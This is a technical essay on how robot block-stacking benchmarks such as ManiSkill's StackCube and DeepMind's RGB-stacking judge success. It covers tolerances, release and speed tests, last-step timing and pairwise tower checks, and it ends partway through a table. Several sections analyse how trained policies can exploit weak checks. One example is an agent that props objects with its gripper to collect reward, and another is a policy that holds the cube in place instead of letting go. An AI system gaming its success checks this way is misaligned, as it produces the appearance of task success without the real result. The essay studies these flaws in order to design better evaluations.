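stable_worldmodel can also vary the size of the cubes, from 20 mm to 80 mm wide, so that policies learn to cope with variety. The targets and the 40 mm tolerance stay the same, which produces errors in both directions.

On paper, the check passes two 60 mm cubes sitting side by side on the table but fails even a perfect stack of two 80 mm cubes. The centres of the 60 mm cubes are both 30 mm above the table, which is 10 mm above the lower target and 30 mm below the upper one. If one cube is 36 mm to one side of the targets and the other is 24 mm to the opposite side, they touch, and each is within 39 mm of its target. The stack of 80 mm cubes fails because the upper cube's centre is 120 mm above the table, while its target is still at 60 mm.

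A fixed height band has a similar weakness even when the check measures one cube's position relative to the other. In the tilt formula, the allowed tilt depends on the width of the band relative to h. A 5 mm tolerance limits a 40 mm cube on its edge to 17 degrees and an 80 mm cube to about 8 degrees. It sets no limit for cubes narrower than about 24 mm, because their centres rise by less than 5 mm even at 45 degrees.

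A narrower height band accepts less tilt but requires a more accurate expected height. In D-Robotics' *block handover*, a copy of a task from the two-armed benchmark RoboTwin, a block must end up above a target block with its centre within 1.5 mm of a fixed height of 850 mm. Applied to StackCube's cubes, this band would limit the accepted tilt of a cube resting on its edge to about 4.5 degrees. However, *block handover* loads its blocks from a separate file, and if someone made the target block 2 mm thicker there without changing the 850 mm, the check would reject every correct placement.

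The obvious remedy is to calculate the limits from the objects' dimensions. The expected vertical distance between the objects' centres is half the sum of their heights. The horizontal limit for an upper cube lying flat depends only on the lower object, because the upper cube's centre is always above its own underside. StackCube-v1 uses a single half-width for both cubes, which works only while they are the same size. FrankaCubeStack calculates the height from both widths but fixes the horizontal limit at 20 mm. Shrinking its lower cube from 70 mm to 30 mm would turn that limit from strict to useless, because the upper cube would fall at any offset above 15 mm towards a side.

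### When shapes change

Cubes are easy to design for because their length and width are equal, their height is the same whichever face they rest on, and their centre of mass is in the middle. Other objects lack one or more of these properties.

A cube on a plank 120 mm long and 40 mm wide can stand up to 60 mm off centre along the plank but only 20 mm across it. A circular limit of 20 mm rejects a cube placed 45 mm along the plank, though its centre is still 15 mm from the plank's end. A circular limit of 60 mm accepts cubes well outside the plank's long edges, if something else holds them up. The limits have to differ by direction and turn with the lower object, as those of Popov and colleagues do.

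D-Robotics sets separate limits of 20 mm along two horizontal axes that are fixed to the room, regardless of how the lower object is turned. If the lower object were a 40 mm cube turned by 45 degrees, an upper cube 19 mm off along both axes would pass, although its centre would be 27 mm from the lower cube's centre, directly towards one side, and 7 mm beyond the edge.

Height becomes ambiguous when an object can rest on different faces. A box measuring 40 by 60 by 80 mm has its centre 20, 30 or 40 mm above the surface, depending on which face is down. A 5 mm band around 30 mm rejects two of the three sound placements. A band wide enough for all three also accepts many tilted boxes. The check can avoid this by using the box's orientation to identify which face is down, then applying a narrow band around the height for that face.

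The result of an alignment check also depends on the reference point, as it did for the flipped Lego brick. A simulator's "position" for an object may be the middle of the smallest box that encloses it, or a point the modeller chose. In an L-shaped block made of three 20 mm cubes, the centre of mass is almost 5 mm from the middle of the enclosing square. A check that measures from the middle can misjudge the distance to the edge by nearly 5 mm, as much as the margin between a fairly safe 40 mm cube and one about to fall.

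A more general check would replace the fixed tolerance with a minimum margin between the upper object's centre of mass and the edge of the support region. This handles planks, L-shaped blocks and mixed sizes with a single rule. It works less well on sloping faces, where a block can slide off even when its centre of mass is well inside the support region.

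## DeepMind's RGB-stacking: three definitions of a stack for irregular shapes

*Beyond Pick-and-Place* (Lee, Devin and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepMind's RGB-stacking task, which deliberately uses objects with sloping faces. A robot arm works over a basket with slanted sides and a flat floor 25 cm square. The basket holds a red, a green and a blue object, and the arm has 20 seconds to put the red one on the blue one. The green object is a distraction and an obstacle. The policy sends 20 commands a second, so an attempt lasts 400 steps. On the real robots, it receives two camera images and readings from the arm's own sensors, but not the objects' coordinates.

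All the objects derive from one cube. The designers gave it more sides, tapered it, slanted it or stretched it, and combined these changes to produce 152 shapes for 3D printing. DeepMind (2021) released the models, the robot's design and a version of the simulator for other laboratories to use. For their tests, Lee and colleagues chose five fixed sets of three objects, which they call triplets.

| Triplet | Red object | Blue object | Main difficulty |
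|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tapered block | Many-sided block | Red slips out of a careless grip, and blue can roll |
| 2 | Slanted block | Tapered block | Blue may lie with a sloping face upwards, so the arm has to tip it over first |
| 3 | Bar 15 cm long | Slanted block | Red has to balance |
| 4 | Cube | Larger rectangular block | The two centres have to line up |
| 5 | Ten-sided block, almost a cylinder | Cube | Red rolls off easily |

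### Why a stack was hard to define

Lee and colleagues write that a stack is "surprisingly difficult to define for a large set of geometric shapes", even though everyone knows what one should look like. One reason is that the height of an object's centre depends on which face is down. The tapered blue block of Triplet 2 measures 46 by 49 by 63 mm, according to DeepMind's guide to the shapes, *RGB-objects for robotic manipulation*. If we ignore the taper, its centre is between 23 and 31.5 mm above the floor. The height varies far more for the red bar of Triplet 3, whose centre is 75 mm above the surface beneath it when the bar stands on end.

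The right horizontal position also depends on the block's shape. A slanted block's top face is off to one side of its centre of mass, so a red object in the middle of that face can tip over the blue block beneath it. On a long block, the safe offset depends on the direction.

The real robots also provide much less information than a simulator does. Three cameras track the objects by colour. For each colour, a program finds the largest patch in each image, calculates its centre, and combines the views into one 3D position. This provides no contact flags and no orientation, so the check can't determine which face is down. The position is also imprecise, so one stage of the training reward allows an error of 1 cm to absorb tracking noise.

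### The three definitions side by side

On the real robots, red counts as stacked on blue when all three of these conditions hold:

z(red) − z(blue) > 25 mm

horizontal distance between the centres < 30 mm

f < 30

Here z is the height of an object's centre, and f is the position of the gripper's fingers on a scale from 0 (fully open) to 255 (closed). The first two conditions describe a cylindrical region, 6 cm across, that starts 25 mm above the blue object's centre. Lee and colleagues gave the region no upper limit so that it would suit objects of any size, including the bar standing on end.

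The evaluation in simulation uses a different test. The horizontal distance may be up to 50 mm and the height difference must be at least 20 mm. The red object must touch the blue one but not the robot or the basket.

Training uses a third definition, inside a shaped reward with five stages, each scored from 0 to 1: grasping, lifting, hovering, stacking and leaving. At every step, the program takes the score of the most advanced stage that scores above 0.1, adds 1 for each earlier stage, and divides the total by 5. The maximum reward per step is therefore 0.2 for grasping, 0.4 for lifting and 0.6 for hovering. The stacking score is 1 if the red object's centre is within 30 mm horizontally, and 10 mm vertically, of a point 40 mm above the blue object's centre, and 0 otherwise, so the reward for a stack is 0.8. In the leaving stage, the reward increases to a maximum of 1 as the gripper rises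 towards a height 10 cm above the red object.

The printed formula for the stacking stage doesn't match that description. It sets the score to zero if

z(red) − z(blue) + 40 mm > 10 mm.

In any real stack the red object is higher than the blue one, so the left side is above 40 mm and the score would always be zero. The formula would give a nonzero score only when red was at least 30 mm *below* blue, so the plus sign is almost certainly a misprint for a minus. Even with a minus, the formula would lack a lower limit on the height, as the two Isaac Lab functions do. The comparison below follows the written description, which has neither problem.

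| | Real robots | Simulated evaluation | Stacking stage in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal distance | Under 30 mm | Up to 50 mm | Up to 30 mm |
| Red's centre above blue's | More than 25 mm | At least 20 mm | 30 to 50 mm |
| Red touches blue | Not tested | Required | Not tested |
| Red touches the basket | Not tested | Forbidden | Not tested |
| Release | Fingers open | Red must not touch the robot | Extra reward for moving away |

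The height limits are easier to compare as object sizes. If both objects lie flat and have their centres at mid-height, their combined height must be more than 50 mm on the real robots, at least 40 mm in the simulated evaluation, and between 60 and 100 mm in training. If the tapered blue block of Triplet 2 stood on end, 63 mm tall, the training reward would reject any red object more than 37 mm thick on top of it, however well placed. It would also reject the bar of Triplet 3 standing on end.

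These false failures do little harm during training, because a policy can still earn the full reward by laying the objects flat. They would matter more in an evaluation, which should give credit for any sound stack. That is presumably why both evaluation checks drop the upper limit on height.

### What contact flags bought, and what their absence cost

Lee and colleagues explain that the simulator's contact information let them increase the cylinder's radius from 30 to 50 mm and stop checking how far the gripper had opened. The wider circle has almost three times the area and matters most for long blue objects. For example, a red cube might rest securely on a rectangular block with its centre 40 mm from the block's centre. The simulated evaluation would accept this stack, but the real-robot check would reject it.

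Lee and colleagues describe Triplet 4 as an easy triplet whose main challenge is aligning the centres, which a stack needs to count as successful. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the success check, because the blue block is large enough to hold the cube well off centre.

The lack of contact flags also weakens the test for release on the real robot. That test uses only the distance between the gripper's fingers, which open to 85 mm, so a red object that would roll away without support can pass by leaning on one open finger. The same object would fail in simulation because it touches the robot.

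Lee and colleagues saw something very close to this when they moved the objects into awkward positions by hand and watched what their best agent did. With Triplet 5, the gripper often stayed near the ten-sided object after stacking it. When the blue cube lay on a slope and no stack could have stood unaided, the gripper sometimes supported the object until the end of the episode.

It is unclear from the report whether the check accepted those attempts, so they aren't confirmed exploits. But the agent had an incentive to learn the behaviour, because the real-robot check supplied the reward in its last round of training, which used 85,213 attempts on real robots. The earlier training reward didn't discourage propping either. An object in the right position earned 0.8 per step even if the gripper was supporting it, and that was the most the policy could get when the object would fall as soon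 as the gripper left.

With Triplet 4, the agent usually centred the cube, but it did not try to correct the occasional stack that ended up off centre. Lee and colleagues found this surprising. If the offset was above 30 mm, the stack was sound but received no reward.

### Testing the real-robot check with actual sizes

Two ordinary objects side by side on the floor can't pass the real-robot check. If each is as large as the tapered block, their centres are at least 46 mm apart horizontally and differ in height by at most 8.5 mm. The more interesting cases involve the green object or the long bar. All the acceptances described below are theoretical.

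#### Red on green

Suppose the green object stands against the blue one and is slightly taller, so the red object can rest on green alone. Red stays up only if its centre of mass is above green, which puts that point more than half of blue's width from blue's centre.

If the blue object is 46 mm wide in that direction, half its width is 23 mm, 7 mm short of the 30 mm limit. The check therefore accepts a red object on the wrong block if the red object's centre is within 7 mm of the edge nearest to blue. If the blue object's 63 mm side lies in that direction, half its width is 31.5 mm, which exceeds the limit, so this false success is impossible. A policy is unlikely to aim for such a narrow strip, but a careless placement could end there.

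The simulated evaluation rejects this state because red isn't touching blue. However, it has no rule against touching green, and its wider limit lets it accept a different false stack. Suppose green and blue are equally tall, 46 mm wide and side by side, and a long red object lies across both with its centre directly over green's. The state passes because the red object touches blue and their centres are 46 mm apart horizontally, even though green could support the red object by itself. The real-robot check rejects this state because 46 mm is over its limit.

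#### The 15 cm bar

A bar standing on end beside the blue object easily meets the height condition. Its centre is 75 mm above the floor, at least 43 mm higher than the centre of a block the size of the one in Triplet 2. The horizontal condition is much harder to meet. The horizontal distance between the centres is half the blue object's width plus half the bar's thickness, so the width and thickness must add up to less than 60 mm. Next to a blue object 46 mm wide, the bar would have to be thinner than 14 mm. A bar that thin would tip over if tilted about 5 degrees, so the check is fairly unlikely to accept this kind of false stack.

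The real-robot check is less reliable if the bar leans. Suppose one end of the bar is on the floor and its underside rests on the top edge of a blue block 46 mm wide and 49 mm high. If the bar is 30 mm thick and touches the block 65 mm from the bar's lower end, it slopes at about 49 degrees. The bar's centre is then 28 mm horizontally from the block's centre and 42 mm above it, which the check counts as a stack if the gripper is open.

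The bar stays in place if the friction coefficient is about 0.6 or more, or if the green object or the side of the basket stops the bar's lower end from sliding. In simulation, the objects and basket have coefficients of about 1, so the bar would stay in place, but the evaluation rejects it because it touches the basket.

The real-robot check could exclude many leaning bars with a height limit, but only if it knew the bar's orientation, because the leaning bar, at 42 mm above the block's centre, is at a normal height for a stack. Tracking the two ends of the bar would reveal the lean, since one end would be on the floor.

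### Why success depends on the last step

All the evaluations check for a stack at the end of the episode. Lee and colleagues chose this rule to exclude attempts in which the red object is briefly above the blue one and then falls off. This is a serious concern with irregular shapes, because a nearly round object can stay on a cube for a moment before it rolls away.

The rule replaces a direct test of stability. None of the three definitions measures speed, so an object that is still rolling at step 400 passes if it hasn't yet left the permitted region. The test is demanding if the arm finishes early, because the stack then has to stay up for several seconds, but the stack hardly has to stay up at all if the arm finishes just before time runs out.

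The average rewards show how much this varies. Each step with a stack adds 1 to an episode's reward. On Triplet 4, four people controlling the simulated arm with game pads ended 59% of their attempts with a stack and averaged 39 points. A scripted controller succeeded in 66% of its attempts there and averaged 128. If nearly all the points came from successful attempts, the people's stacks had lasted about 3 seconds when the episode ended, and the script's almost 10. The script's stacks therefore passed a longer test, but the success rate counts both equally.

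Checking only the last step also doesn't prevent propping. A policy that can't build a free-standing stack scores best by holding the object in place until the episode ends, so the check must require the gripper to move away.

### Results by triplet

Lee and colleagues first trained policies in simulation, using the shaped reward and giving the policies the objects' positions as input. They then trained another policy to imitate these using only camera images and the arm's sensor readings. Finally, they ran a policy of this kind on real robots and trained a new one on the recorded attempts, giving more weight to actions that led to higher reward. The table shows the percentage of attempts that ended with a stack.

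| | Triplet 1 | Triplet 2 | Triplet 3 | Triplet 4 | Triplet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in simulation | 37 | 36 | 35 | 59 | 66 |
| Script, in simulation | 35 | 30 | 27 | 66 | 67 |
| Script, on real robots | 36.3 | 23.0 | 34.4 | 84.9 | 77.6 |
| Agent trained only in simulation, on real robots | 72.8 | 48.8 | 61.0 | 85.1 | 71.9 |
| Best agent, on real robots | 87.3 | 68.3 | 75.3 | 88.3 | 88.8 |

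The best agent averaged 81.6% on the real robots, compared with 51.2% for the script. Almost all of the advantage comes from the triplets that require more than picking up and placing. The agent beat the script by 51 percentage points on Triplet 1 but by only 3.4 on Triplet 4, a gap small enough to be due to chance given the number of attempts.

The script does so well on Triplet 4 because it targets the quantity the check measures. It ignores the objects' shapes and orientations, carries the red object to a point above the blue object's centre, lowers it and opens the gripper, then tries again if no stack results. These steps are enough to stack a cube on a large flat block.

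Another agent, which had never trained on any of the test objects, scored 91.1% on Triplet 4, slightly more than the best agent, but only 25.0% on Triplet 1. A high score on Triplet 4 therefore indicates little more than accurate centring.

On Triplet 5, the policy that collected the real-robot data succeeded in 72.0% of attempts, and the best agent, trained on that data, reached 88.8%. This is the triplet on which the agent propped up the red object, so some of the improvement could come from propped objects that the check accepted, but Lee and colleagues give no count. They call their observations of the agent's behaviour anecdotal, and they had arranged the objects to be difficult, so propping may be rarer in normal attempts.

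The simulated and real percentages are not directly comparable, because they come from different checks. The wider cylinder should make success easier in simulation, but on Triplet 4 the script succeeded 66% of the time in simulation and 85% on real robots. The agent trained only in simulation also did worse in simulation on that triplet, with about 72% against 85% on real robots. On Triplet 3 the order is reversed, with 81% in simulation and 61% on real robots.

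Other differences could easily outweigh the change of check. The simulated trials start with the objects turned at random in every direction, while the real ones randomise only the objects' positions and leave orientation to chance. The objects also slide off each other differently in the two settings. Isolating the effect of the check would require applying several tolerances to the same attempts. Lee and colleagues tested many other design choices in this way, including the network's structure and the delay between command and movement, but they report no such test for the 30 mm and 50 mm limits.

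### How later work kept or changed the check

*Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (Lampe, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2023) uses the same five triplets and keeps the rule that only the end of the episode counts. It also requires the gripper to move away, so that a point between the fingertips is at least 10 cm from the red object's centre of mass. This prevents the gripper from propping up most of the objects, because the fingers can't reach that far. The long bar may be an exception. Its end is 7.5 cm from its centre, so an open finger could in theory still hold that end up.

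Their robots learned entirely from real attempts, without a simulator or human demonstrations. Ten robots collected about 330,000 episodes, after which the policy succeeded in 26% of attempts. Training a larger network on the same episodes raised the success rate to 92%. With about 70,000 more episodes, the final policy reached 96%, 97%, 95%, 95% and 98% on Triplets 1 to 5.

Lampe and colleagues list these results beside the 82% average of Lee and colleagues' best agent. The two papers use different checks, and the newer one is harder to satisfy because of the withdrawal rule. That difference alone would make the improvement at least as large as it looks, but the force limits changed too. Lee and colleagues ended an attempt when the wrist sensor measured more than 2 newtons horizontally or 2.5 vertically, whereas Lampe and colleagues allowed 20. The higher limit must help with Triplet 2,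 where the arm often has to push the blue block over. Giving the policy force readings also raised its success rate there from 43% to 78%.

The later check takes its stacking condition from Lee and colleagues' training reward, which has the same 30 mm limit. The 95% on Triplet 4 shows that an accurate enough policy can meet this limit almost every time, so the limit can't be what kept the earlier agents near 90%.

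The withdrawal rule made learning harder. A policy trained only on the reward for stacking and withdrawing averaged 74% success. A network of the same size that was also trained on five easier goals, such as lifting the red object or holding it above the blue one, reached 86%. On Triplet 1, the first scored 51% and the second 87%.

A success check can also influence policies that never receive a reward. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes Gato, a single DeepMind network that learned many unrelated tasks by imitation. For the part of the benchmark that tests unfamiliar shapes, Gato's data included 387,000 successful simulated attempts and 15,000 real ones, all by an agent from Lee and colleagues. A check probably decided which simulated attempts were successful, so any false success would have become an example to copy. The check used in simulation at least excludes objects that the robot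 is touching.

*RoboCat* (2023), which describes a later DeepMind network, also varied which colour was stacked on which. In one group of results for Triplet 5, success ranged from 48% to 77% depending on the order. A check that covers all six orders must work for every pairing of the three shapes, so it needs either limits calculated for each pair or a very loose height condition like the open cylinder.

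Two studies from November 2026 handle the same weaknesses differently. *RoboColosseum* (2026) evaluates robots in ordinary surroundings and includes a task of stacking one bowl on another, scored out of 4. A bowl that is in place but "unstable, misaligned, or not fully released" gets 3, and only a stable, released stack gets 4. The scale separates the propped and off-centre cases from complete successes, but it gives no distances or times, so the scorer has to judge what counts as misaligned.

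*Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) uses robosuite's stacking test in simulation and requires each stack to pass it for ten control steps in a row after the release, which is half a second at robosuite's default rate. The required time is the same whether the robot finishes early or late. The paper's policies stacked successfully in 71.6% of attempts on average.

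## Release, rest and timing: telling a standing stack from a held or falling one

A position test can't distinguish a cube at rest from one that the fingers are holding or that has just begun to fall. The source code of ManiSkill's StackCube-v1 therefore adds two conditions. The gripper must not be grasping the red cube, and the cube must be moving at no more than 1 cm/s and rotating at no more than 0.5 radians (29 degrees) per second. ManiSkill's two-arm version requires both arms to let go but sets no speed limit. Neither check specifies how long the state must last, so that depends on whether the evaluation counts a pass at any step, only at the last step, or only after several passes in a row.

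### When a cube counts as released

ManiSkill's *mani_skill.agents* page lists a function that returns true if the robot is grasping a given object, but each robot's code defines the test. The usual test is the two-finger rule that robosuite applies. For the simulated Fetch robot in Stanford Vision and Learning Lab's *Embodiments*, for example, an object counts as held only if it touches the inner part of both fingers. If StackCube's Panda arm follows this rule, as it probably does, a cube that leans on one finger counts as released. That cube would then pass the whole check if it were still and within the position limits.

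The two-finger rule can also miss a real grasp. *HACMan++* (2024), a study of robots that choose among ready-made movements, reports that MuJoCo sometimes detected only one fingertip touching an object that the gripper held by a corner and could lift. In a stacking check, that error would make a held cube look released. *HACMan++* uses the test to decide which movements to allow, not to judge success, and it catches the missed grasps with a second rule that also counts an object as grasped if it is above the table by at least twice its largest dimension. In a tower of 4 cm cubes, the third cube's centre is 10 cm above the table, beyond the 8 cm limit, so a stacking check with this rule would treat the cube as held even after the robot had moved away.

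A check that forbids all contact with the gripper avoids both problems, but only if it counts very light touches. *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for following instructions, uses a threshold of 0.1 newtons to detect which object a robot touches first, and notes that this also registers incidental touches. A finger can prop up a cube with less force than that. If a 4 cm cube with the density of water has its centre 1 mm past the edge of the cube below, an upward force of 0.03 newtons (1/21 of its weight) at the outer edge of its underside is enough to stop it falling.

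After releasing a block, the robot must still move its hand away, which can disturb the stack. According to ManiSkill's *Custom Robots*, each of the Panda's fingers travels up to 40 mm, so a fully open gripper leaves about 20 mm on either side of a 40 mm cube. StackCube-v1 can pass at that moment, while the hand is still around the cube. In *Forward Dynamics Models* (2026), a real robot builds a tower of three blocks, and every placement includes withdrawing without disturbing the stack. In *RecastVLA* (2026), a robot's stack collapsed between 31 and 39 seconds into a recording, and the notes on the task list instability and contact with the arm as characteristic causes. Lampe and colleagues added a rule requiring a 10 cm gap between gripper and object, so the robot must withdraw before the stack counts.

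### Speed limits and simulator noise

By default, ManiSkill counts an object as static if it moves slower than 1 cm/s and rotates slower than 0.1 radians per second (*Source code for mani_skill.utils.structs.actor*). The StackCube-v1 task keeps the linear limit but raises the angular limit to 0.5 radians per second. According to a comment in the task code, GPU simulation "can be fast but unstable", and the angular velocity is rather high even though the cube isn't really rotating.

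The comment doesn't give the cause, but a likely cause is the way physics engines handle contact. At each step, the engine repeats a correction a fixed number of times and stops before the answer is exact. ManiSkill recommends at least 15 repetitions for manipulation, although fewer would run faster. The remaining error can nudge one corner of a resting cube up at one step and down at the next. If a physics step lasts 0.01 seconds, a rotation of 0.06 degrees in one step corresponds to about 0.1 radians per second, the default limit.

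With the default, a good stack would therefore fail the check at some steps and pass at others. More accurate simulation would slow down training, so the most efficient solution is to raise the limit above the noise.

StackCube's high angular limit of 0.5 radians per second does little harm, because a toppling cube must also meet the linear limit of 10 mm/s. A 40 mm cube placed slightly too far out pivots on the top edge of the lower cube, which is almost directly beneath the upper cube's centre and about 20 mm away from it. At 0.5 radians per second the centre therefore moves at about 10 mm/s, so raising the angular limit further would admit no more toppling cubes of this size. The centre of a 20 mm cube moves at only 5 mm/s at that rate of rotation, so the angular limit is the stricter one for cubes of that size.

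Comparing the cube's orientation at two moments half a second apart would deal with the noise more directly. A cube that is really turning at 0.1 radians per second turns nearly 3 degrees in that time, while jitter mostly cancels out.

### Whether holding on pays

StackCube's shaped reward depends on how far the task has progressed:

| State of the red cube | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Not yet grasped | 0 to 2, rising as the hand approaches |
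| Carried | 4 to 5, rising as the cube nears its place |
| In place, held still | 6.75 |
| In place, released, still moving | 6.5 to 7 |
| Success | 8 |

The value of 6.75 comes from a formula that applies once a cube has passed the position test. The formula adds 6 to the average of two terms. The first is the gripper's opening as a fraction of its maximum, which is 40/80, or 0.5, for a gripper closed on a 40 mm cube. The second rises to 1 as the cube comes to rest.

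A successful release therefore always yields more reward than holding on, but the gain is only 1.25 per step, and a failed release can lose much more. If the cube falls and the policy then receives 2 per step, releasing is worthwhile only if it succeeds at least 79% of the time. If the policy quickly picks the cube up again and receives about 4.7 per step, the threshold is 62%. These figures use the same assumptions as those for robosuite's Stack task. Here too, a clumsy policy can get more reward by holding the cube in place, even though the reward has a term for opening the gripper.

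If success ends the episode, a policy earns far more reward by holding the cube than by releasing it. ManiSkill's *Setup* guide describes an option that controls whether a scene resets on success. Suppose the cube is in place at step 20 of a 50-step episode. Letting go would earn 8 once, while holding on for the other 30 steps would earn about 200. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains on an adapted StackCube that resets on success, but avoids this incentive by bootstrapping. At the reset, the algorithm adds its estimate of the rewards that would have followed if the episode had continued.

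The reward in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* uses another way to remove the incentive to keep holding the cube. It rewards improvement in the cube's position, not the position itself, so holding the cube still adds nothing. Each step also subtracts 0.01, and success adds 10. The position reward stops once the robot releases the cube, so releasing it is better than waiting even if it might fall, because a fall brings no further penalty for moving away from the target.

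### A cube that is starting to topple

The speed limits can reject a falling cube only once it has picked up speed. A cube in free fall reaches 1 cm/s in about a millisecond. If the gripper drops it from 4 mm too high, which is within StackCube's height band, it falls for 29 milliseconds but is slow enough to pass only during the first millisecond.

Toppling starts more slowly. Let h be half the cube's width, and let e be the distance by which its centre is past the edge of the lower cube. When the cube has tilted by a small angle θ, gravity turns it about that edge with a torque of mg(e + hθ), where m is the cube's mass and g is 9.81 m/s². The cube's moment of inertia about the edge, its resistance to being turned, is very nearly (5/3)mh². If it starts flat and at rest, its angular speed after t seconds is

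ω = (ke/h) sinh(kt), with k = √(3g/5h).

For a 40 mm cube, h is 20 mm and k is about 17 per second. The table assumes that the fingers leave without disturbing the upper cube, that the upper cube doesn't slip, and that the lower one stays put. The check runs 20 times a second.

| Centre past the edge | Time to reach 0.1 rad/s | Time to reach 0.5 rad/s | Checks passed at the 0.5 limit | Time until the position test fails |
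|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 0.007 s | 0.03 s | 0 or 1 | 0.20 s |
| 0.1 mm | 0.06 s | 0.14 s | 2 or 3 | 0.33 s |
| 0.01 mm | 0.18 s | 0.28 s | 5 or 6 | 0.47 s |

Each step down the table adds about 0.13 seconds because the early motion is exponential. The last column shows the effect of the speed limits. Without them, as in the two-arm task, a cube 1 mm past the edge keeps passing until it has tilted almost 40 degrees, which takes three or four checks.

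These false successes are rare, since the cube's centre must land in a strip about a tenth of a millimetre wide to pass more than once or twice. In practice the fingers also tend to push the cube slightly, which shortens the times. As with the falling cube in robosuite's task, the effect on training is negligible, but an evaluation that requires only one pass records the cube as stacked.

### Any step, last step or a run of steps

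Many evaluations require the success check to pass only once. Meta-World, a widely used set of robot-arm tasks, counts an episode as successful if the success flag is 1 at any point. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which uses a model to compute robots' rewards from video, does the same. It states that brief successes count and that this matches earlier work. ManiSkill's recommended evaluation keeps the simulation running after a success and records both "success_once" and "success_at_end". For learning from demonstrations, ManiSkill's documentation describes "success_once" as generally the only one that matters. RLinf's *Training Metrics* guide also calls it the most useful signal.

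The choice makes a measurable difference. *ManiSkill-HAB* (2024), a benchmark of household tidying, reports both figures for policies that put an object down, over 1,000 episodes per object. The table shows both figures for two objects.

| Object | Policy | Success at any step | Success at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 002 | Reinforcement learning, this object only | 69.4% | 65.4% |
| 002 | Reinforcement learning, all objects | 67.8% | 58.0% |
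| 002 | Imitation of demonstrations | 70.4% | 61.1% |
| 003 | Reinforcement learning, this object only | 54.1% | 40.5% |
| 003 | Reinforcement learning, all objects | 52.6% | 42.9% |
| 003 | Imitation of demonstrations | 47.3% | 35.7% |

The gap between success at any step and success at the last step ranges from 4 to 14 percentage points, and the choice of measure changes how the policies rank. For object 002, imitation comes first when success at any step counts, but the policy trained on that object alone leads by 4 points at the last step. The any-step leads are small enough to be chance. A success lost by the last step was not necessarily false, because the arm may put an object down properly and then knock it over. The task was placing a single object on a shelf, and the gap could be larger in stacking because a stack is easier to knock down.

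An any-step rule also counts states that the robot did nothing to produce. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) found that 5 of 200 simulated scenes passed after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had meaningfully acted. The same five passed for every policy, so a robot that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. The remedy was to exclude these scenes and watch a recording of every claimed success. Checking only the last step doesn't help when the first pass ends the episode, because the step that passes is then the last step.

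People who judge real robots can wait to see whether a stack stays up. In *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026), a mug that the robot pulls into a square must still be inside it after all motion stops, and a stacked bowl must rest stably without either bowl tipping over. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) requires a stable arrangement that the robot isn't grasping, but stops the attempt as soon as the evaluator declares success, so a late collapse could go unseen. *COBRA-PPM* (2024), which plans where a robot should place each block of a tower, is stricter than either because it fails an attempt if the tower falls at any point, even if the robot could rebuild it.

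Code can imitate the wait by requiring several passes in a row. At 20 checks a second and with StackCube's speed limits, three passes still accept a toppling cube up to about 0.2 mm past the edge. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* requires ten passes, which would accept a toppling cube only within a thousandth of a millimetre of the edge, too small a margin to matter in practice.

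Noise does more harm as the required run of passing checks gets longer. If jitter pushes a sound stack over the speed limit at one step in ten, independently each time, the stack fails a last-step test 10% of the time and a given run of ten checks 65% of the time. Jitter hardly affects an any-step test, which may be part of its appeal. A designer who wants a long run therefore needs a looser speed limit, or a test of how far the cube has moved since the run began.

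### Pushing the stack

Waiting doesn't rule out a precarious stack, because a cube whose centre is 1 mm inside the edge of its support stays up indefinitely if nothing touches it. Giving the stack a small push is the most direct way to test whether it would survive one.

A steady horizontal force F through the centre of a 40 mm cube, directed towards the nearest edge of support, tips the cube if

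F / W > s / 20,

where W is the cube's weight and s is the distance in millimetres from its centre of mass to that edge. A force equal to a quarter of the weight, or 0.16 newtons for a cube with the density of water, topples every cube with a margin below 5 mm. Cubes with a larger margin stay up, if friction stops them sliding. Tilting the table by 14 degrees would have the same effect. The size of the push thus sets the minimum margin directly, and the designer can choose it to match the bumps that the stack will face later.

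None of the stacking checks described so far includes such a push, but one is easy to add in a simulator. ManiSkill has functions that apply a force to an object's centre of mass and that save and restore its position and speed. A program could wait for the ordinary check to pass, save the scene, push the upper cube for half a second and check whether it stays, then restore the scene and try another direction. For two cubes with their sides parallel, four directions are enough. The extra simulation runs only after the ordinary check passes, so it adds little work early in training, when stacks are rare.

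A physical robot can't undo a push that knocks the stack down, so it is better to test the placement before letting go. In *Tactile Estimation of Extrinsic Contact Patch for Stable Placement* (2023), the robot uses touch sensors to estimate the area of contact between the piece in its gripper and the piece below, then moves towards a more stable position before releasing. Every trial began in a position from which the piece would have toppled on release, and a robot that let go without adjusting failed every time. The robot using touch succeeded in 5 to 8 of every 10 trials when placing on a single piece, and in 34 of 60 when placing on top of two pieces. A trial succeeded if the piece stayed up after release, so these figures don't measure how much of a push the finished stacks could take.

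*Precise Object Placement Using Force-Torque Feedback* (2024) uses the forces and torques that the robot measures as it presses an object down. In 16 of 46 stacking trials, the starting position was already stable, and the robot recognised this every time. With so few trials, the true rate could be as low as about 83%. The method succeeded in only 17% of the harder trials. It often moved the object the wrong way, and on a ramp it never found a stable position because it assumed that moving up the slope would lead to one.

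## Towers and pyramids: why checking blocks in pairs can fail

Most stacking checks compare one upper object with one lower object. Requiring every neighbouring pair in a taller tower to pass the same check can give the wrong result, because each block carries the weight of everything above it, while a pairwise check covers only the next block up.

### How small shifts add up

Three 4 cm cubes of equal weight are stacked with their sides parallel, each 15 mm to the right of the one below. A pairwise test with an alignment tolerance of 20 mm passes both pairs, and either pair would stand on its own. But the centres of the upper two cubes are 15 mm and 30 mm to the right of the bottom cube's centre, so their joint centre of mass is 22.5 mm to the right of it. That is 2.5 mm past the bottom cube's edge, so the upper two cubes tip over together.

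The same calculation works for any number of cubes. If k cubes stand above the base and each is shifted by d from the one below, their distances from the base's centre are d, 2d and so on up to kd. The average of these is (k + 1)d/2, which must be less than 20 mm, so

d < 40/(k + 1) mm.

A cube higher up has fewer cubes above it, so the limit there is looser and the base decides whether the tower stands.

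| Cubes above the base | Limit on an equal shift | Top cube's distance from the base's centre at that limit |
|---|---|---|
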